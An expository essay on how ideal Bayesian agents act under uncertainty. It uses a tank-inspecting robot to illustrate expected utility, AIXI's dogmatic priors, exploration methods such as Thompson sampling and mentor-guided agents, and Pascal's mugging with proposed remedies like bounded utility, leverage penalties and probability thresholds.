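An agent can avoid certainty about any empirical claim it can state. The tank robot can give a leak, a backwards gauge and a corrupted memory one chance in a million each, and use Jeffrey's rule when it is unsure of a reading. It will still give zero probability to most exact values of a continuous quantity, but those zeros don't prevent it from learning if it gives a positive probability to every range around them.

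The other certainties are harder to give up. An agent can be unsure of unproved theorems, or of what its own program will do, only if it stops following the standard probability rules exactly, and the best-developed alternative is too slow to use. It can doubt its long-run success on questions the evidence can decide only if it gives up countable additivity, which can leave it open to deception. Every agent also has some limit on the hypotheses it can represent. It can use a catch-all hypothesis to reserve probability for those beyond the limit, or leave parts of the world undescribed, as Kosoy suggests, but neither method gives it predictions about what it has left out.

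## Acting without certainties

An agent that rules nothing out can still choose what to do. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. This calculation works just as well when none of the probabilities is 0 or 1.

### When the robot orders an inspection

Suppose the tank robot can order an inspection that costs 1 and always finds a leak in time, while an undetected leak costs 500. If the probability of a leak is p, skipping the inspection has an expected cost of 500p, which is more than the cost of the inspection when p is above 0.002.

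At a probability of 0.01, the robot expects to lose 5 by doing nothing, so it inspects. At one in a million, it expects to lose only 0.0005, so it leaves the tank alone, as a robot with a prior of zero would. The robots with these last two priors differ only in how they respond to evidence. If they know that the gauge works, each "leak" reading multiplies the odds of a leak by 9, which raises the one-in-a-million odds but leaves odds of zero unchanged.

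| Prior probability of a leak | Expected cost of not inspecting | "Leak" readings in a row before the robot inspects | "Leak" readings in a row before it thinks a leak more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| One in a million | 0.0005 | 4 | 7 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0000000005 | 10 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The robot that starts at one in a million orders an inspection after four readings, when it puts the probability of a leak at only 0.0065. It doesn't have to believe there is a leak to act. The robot that starts at 0.01 would order an inspection before taking any readings, but if its first reading is "no leak", its probability of a leak falls to 0.0011 and it would no longer order one.

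### Evidence that never arrives

Seven readings is not many, and people overcome much smaller priors all the time. The online post *strong evidence is common* gives the example of someone who wakes up on a bus. Before opening their eyes, they would give almost no probability to the exact scene in front of them, but one look convinces them.

If the tank robot's gauge has a 0.01 probability of being stuck, an unbroken run of "leak" readings can multiply the odds of a leak by at most about 67. If the robot starts with a leak probability of one in a million, those readings never raise it above 0.00007, so the robot never orders an inspection unless it finds some way to check the gauge.

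In *Pascal's Muggle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes people who accept that some claim has a prior of one in a million, and then question every piece of evidence that could have overcome it. In practice they can never change their minds, even though their prior is not especially small.

### A prior that stops the agent from looking

An agent may also fail to collect evidence because it expects that trying to do so would end badly. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that is not part of its environment, assigns a positive probability to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such an agent can still never try anything new.

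Their construction starts with any routine that a computer could follow, and any *universal prior* ξ, meaning one that rules out no computable environment. They then define an environment ν. As long as the agent keeps to the routine, ν behaves just as ξ predicts. If the agent ever departs from it, ν pays a reward of 0 from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The *dogmatic prior* mixes the two:

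ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. Because the mixture includes ξ, the new prior also doesn't rule out any computable environment. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the agent's choices, so the prior in effect gives ν a probability of 1 / (1 + ε) and ξ a probability of ε / (1 + ε).

Say the tank robot's routine is to watch the gauge and never open the inspection hatch. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the routine earns an average of 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the robot is 91% sure that opening the hatch would bring a reward of 0 forever. Even if the remaining 9% chance brought the maximum reward of 1, the robot would expect at most 0.09 from opening the hatch. That is less than 0.3, so it keeps the hatch shut. In general, the agent expects less than ε from departing from its routine, so it sticks to the routine as long as it expects to earn more than ε from it.

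The 91% cannot change while the hatch is shut, because ν and ξ give the same probability to every reading the robot sees, so the Bayes factor between them is always 1. If the robot opened the hatch once and then received any reward above 0, the probability of ν would fall to zero. Unlike a robot with a leak prior of zero, which would keep its belief whatever it observed, this robot keeps its belief only because it never opens the hatch.

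Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. With a dogmatic prior for a routine that gets every third bit right, it also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. If it has to choose among slot machines with different payouts, a dogmatic prior can keep it at any machine that pays something on average, even if others pay more.

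AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the programming language used to describe them. One could object that nobody would choose a prior based on a language in which hell has a very short program. Leike and Hutter agree that such a language is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into doesn't exclude it, because with ε = 0.01, any program from the ordinary language needs at most 7 extra bits in the odd one.

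The choice of language matters much less for prediction. When an agent only has to predict a sequence that a program generates, changing the language changes the number of mistakes by no more than a fixed amount. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that acts, because its prior also determines which data it gets. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have done.

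The problem isn't confined to peculiar priors. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior eventually performs optimally in every computable environment, even on average over time. The agent doesn't regard this as a failure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments are weighted by AIXI's own prior, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. Judged by its own prior, the robot is right to keep the hatch shut, much as a coherent agent always expects its own prior to be the most accurate.

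Some worlds don't have this problem. A Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it can get from any situation to any other, knows that it can, and looks further and further ahead as time goes on. No mistake in such a world is permanent.

### Making the agent explore

In other cases, the designers can make the agent explore more than its prior would lead it to. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a simple way to do this in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent draws an environment at random according to its posterior probabilities, acts for a while as though that environment were the real one, and then draws again.

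The robot with the hatch would usually draw the environment with hell in it and keep the hatch shut. But about one draw in eleven would come from the other part of its prior, and some of those environments make opening the hatch look worthwhile. Sooner or later it would open the hatch and discover that nothing terrible happens. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected performance of an agent using this method approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that the true environment has a positive prior probability, since the agent can never draw an environment with a probability of zero. So keeping zeros out of the prior helps here, though it wasn't enough for AIXI.

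Exploration can reduce an agent's reward. Suppose a slot machine has 101 levers. The first always pays 0.999, one of the other hundred pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An ordinary Bayesian with a moderate horizon pulls the first lever every time and gives up 0.1 over a hundred pulls. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers before it finds the best one and gives up about 50.

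*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq eventually acts optimally in every computable environment, if it looks only a limited distance ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a cruder method, in which a relative of AIXI occasionally takes a random action. This agent gets close to optimal, and how close depends on how often it acts at random.

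But "eventually acts optimally" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because an agent satisfies it even if it falls into a trap it can't escape, where all its actions are equally good. The agent also has to explore possible traps to be sure it isn't missing something better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) assumes that the agent can't reach a state in which it earns nearly the maximum reward forever. It shows that if such an agent is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, every event will either happen or move permanently out of its reach. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. In the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean a great loss of ability.

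The dogmatic agent's fear would have protected it from this. An agent that can't tell a real danger from an imaginary one without testing it has to risk either being harmed or avoiding something harmless, unless someone else already knows the difference. Cohen and colleagues therefore design an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

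Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, even make the agent fearful on purpose. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from anything unfamiliar. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also starts periods of mentor control at random, with a probability that declines over time (0.1 at the thousandth step, 0.01 at the millionth). Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match or outdo its best mentor at almost all times, and that simple kinds of unprecedented event happen first under a mentor's control. The fear hinders learning less than it does in AIXI because the mentors keep exploring, but the agent is only as safe as its mentors.

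### Pascal's mugging

An agent that gives every possibility some probability also has difficulty with enormous stakes. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this in *Pascal's mugging* with a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him many times its value the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay.

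The mugger then says that he has magical powers. He asks how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

and he hands over the wallet.

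Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, argued in *Pascal's Mugging* that an agent with a prior based on simplicity has the same weakness, even if, unlike Pascal, it hears the offer before it names a probability. Such a prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. But some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions, such as "1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros" for a googolplex. A hypothesis can therefore raise the stakes much faster than its probability falls.

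The objection that the mugger might just as well do the opposite of what he promises works only if the two possibilities balance exactly, because even a minute difference in probability matters when the stakes are this large. Even without a mugger, the agent's expected utilities may not add up to any definite number if it can always think of a less probable hypothesis with still greater stakes. It would then have no answer to ordinary questions such as whether to inspect the tank.

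Suppose a stranger tells the tank robot that he will cause a loss of 10²⁰ unless it orders an inspection tonight. If the robot gives his threat a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, it expects to lose 100,000 by ignoring him, so it orders the inspection, although it would not have done so for a one-in-a-million chance of a leak. A robot that gave the threat a probability of zero would ignore him, but would keep ignoring him whatever he did to prove his powers.

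### Limiting the stakes or the probability

One response is to put a limit on utility. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility has no limit. If the robot counted no loss as worse than a million, the stranger's threat would carry an expected loss of at most 10⁻⁹, and the robot could ignore it. But the robot would then treat a loss of a million and a loss of 10²⁰ as equally bad, even if it were sure that one of them was coming. A limit also doesn't protect an agent from every bad prior. AIXI's rewards never exceed 1, but the dogmatic prior still controls its behaviour by making disaster probable rather than enormous.

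Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead. In a world of N people, only a few can decide the fate of all the others, so anyone's prior for being one of those few should be roughly 1/N. This is called a *leverage penalty*. If the mugger promises to save N lives, the expected number of lives saved is about N × 1/N = 1, whatever number he names.

*Pascal's Muggle* examines what happens when such an agent gets good evidence. The mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, and when the agent refuses to believe him, he tears open the sky. Yudkowsky estimates that everything a person could see in a century would have a Bayes factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, which is far less than a googolplex. The agent's prior is above zero but too small for such evidence to overcome, so it must go on disbelieving the mugger. It must also reject a colleague's simple and well-tested theory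 of dark energy if the theory implies that our descendants could number a googolplex.

The penalty is harmless when the numbers are less extreme. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion people who have lived so far might determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. Each of them then has a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being in that position. Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around the room provides far more.

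The agent may also act sensibly without believing the mugger. If seeing the sky torn open is evidence with a Bayes factor of a billion, the expected number of lives saved by paying rises from about one to about a billion, so the agent should pay the five dollars. Its behaviour then depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever, since the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying.

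He would rather reconsider the prior. If someone gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence for it with a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰, updating raises the probability only to 10⁻⁹⁰. He thinks they should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a reasonable number. This departs from conditionalization, and he defends it by arguing that no real agent can work out everything its assumptions imply. He admits that he has not fully specified the procedure. It has the same gaps as the other procedures for revising a prior.

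Doubting the mugger's supernatural claims is not a complete answer either. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who makes no such claims and asks only for a pint of beer. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect all of humanity.

### Ignoring a possibility, or settling it for now

A simpler rule is to ignore any probability below a threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that this may be justified in principle, because very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory. It acknowledges that the choice of threshold is still somewhat arbitrary.

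Under this rule, the agent again treats some probabilities as zero, but only when choosing actions, so its beliefs can still change. Suppose the robot's threshold is one in a billion. It ignores the stranger's threat, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. It also ignores a leak with a prior of one in a trillion, but keeps updating that probability. If the gauge works, four "leak" readings raise the probability above the threshold, and the robot starts taking the leak into account in its decisions.

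Ignoring possibilities below a probability threshold is a problem because the result depends on how the robot divides them up. Say the tank has 3,000 joints, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of leaking. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a robot that considers each joint separately ignores them all. But the probability that at least one leaks is about 0.003, which is high enough to justify an inspection.

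The robot could instead treat a proposition as *settled* for a particular decision. While making that decision, it reasons as though the proposition had probability 1, but only if accounting for the remaining doubt would not change what it does. With a leak probability of one in a million, it can treat the tank as sound when an undetected leak would cost 500, because the expected loss of 0.0005 is far below the price of an inspection. If a leak would cost 5 million, the expected loss would be 5, and the robot could not treat the matter as settled. A fixed threshold of one in 100,000 would make it ignore the leak in both cases.

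This method can handle the 3,000 joints if the robot tests together everything it wants to treat as settled. It also doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation each time. For the inspection decision, it can store 0.002 as a threshold and leave leaks out of its planning until their probability exceeds that.

Settling a proposition in this way does not protect the robot from the mugger, however. At a stake of 10²⁰, a doubt of 10⁻¹⁵ changes the robot's choice, so the robot may not leave that doubt out. To refuse the mugger, it has to limit its utility, assign the threat a lower probability, or ignore the threat regardless of the stakes.

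Once the robot has made the decision, it must also discard what it treated as settled. If it recorded "the tank is sound" as evidence, it would again assign a leak a probability of zero.
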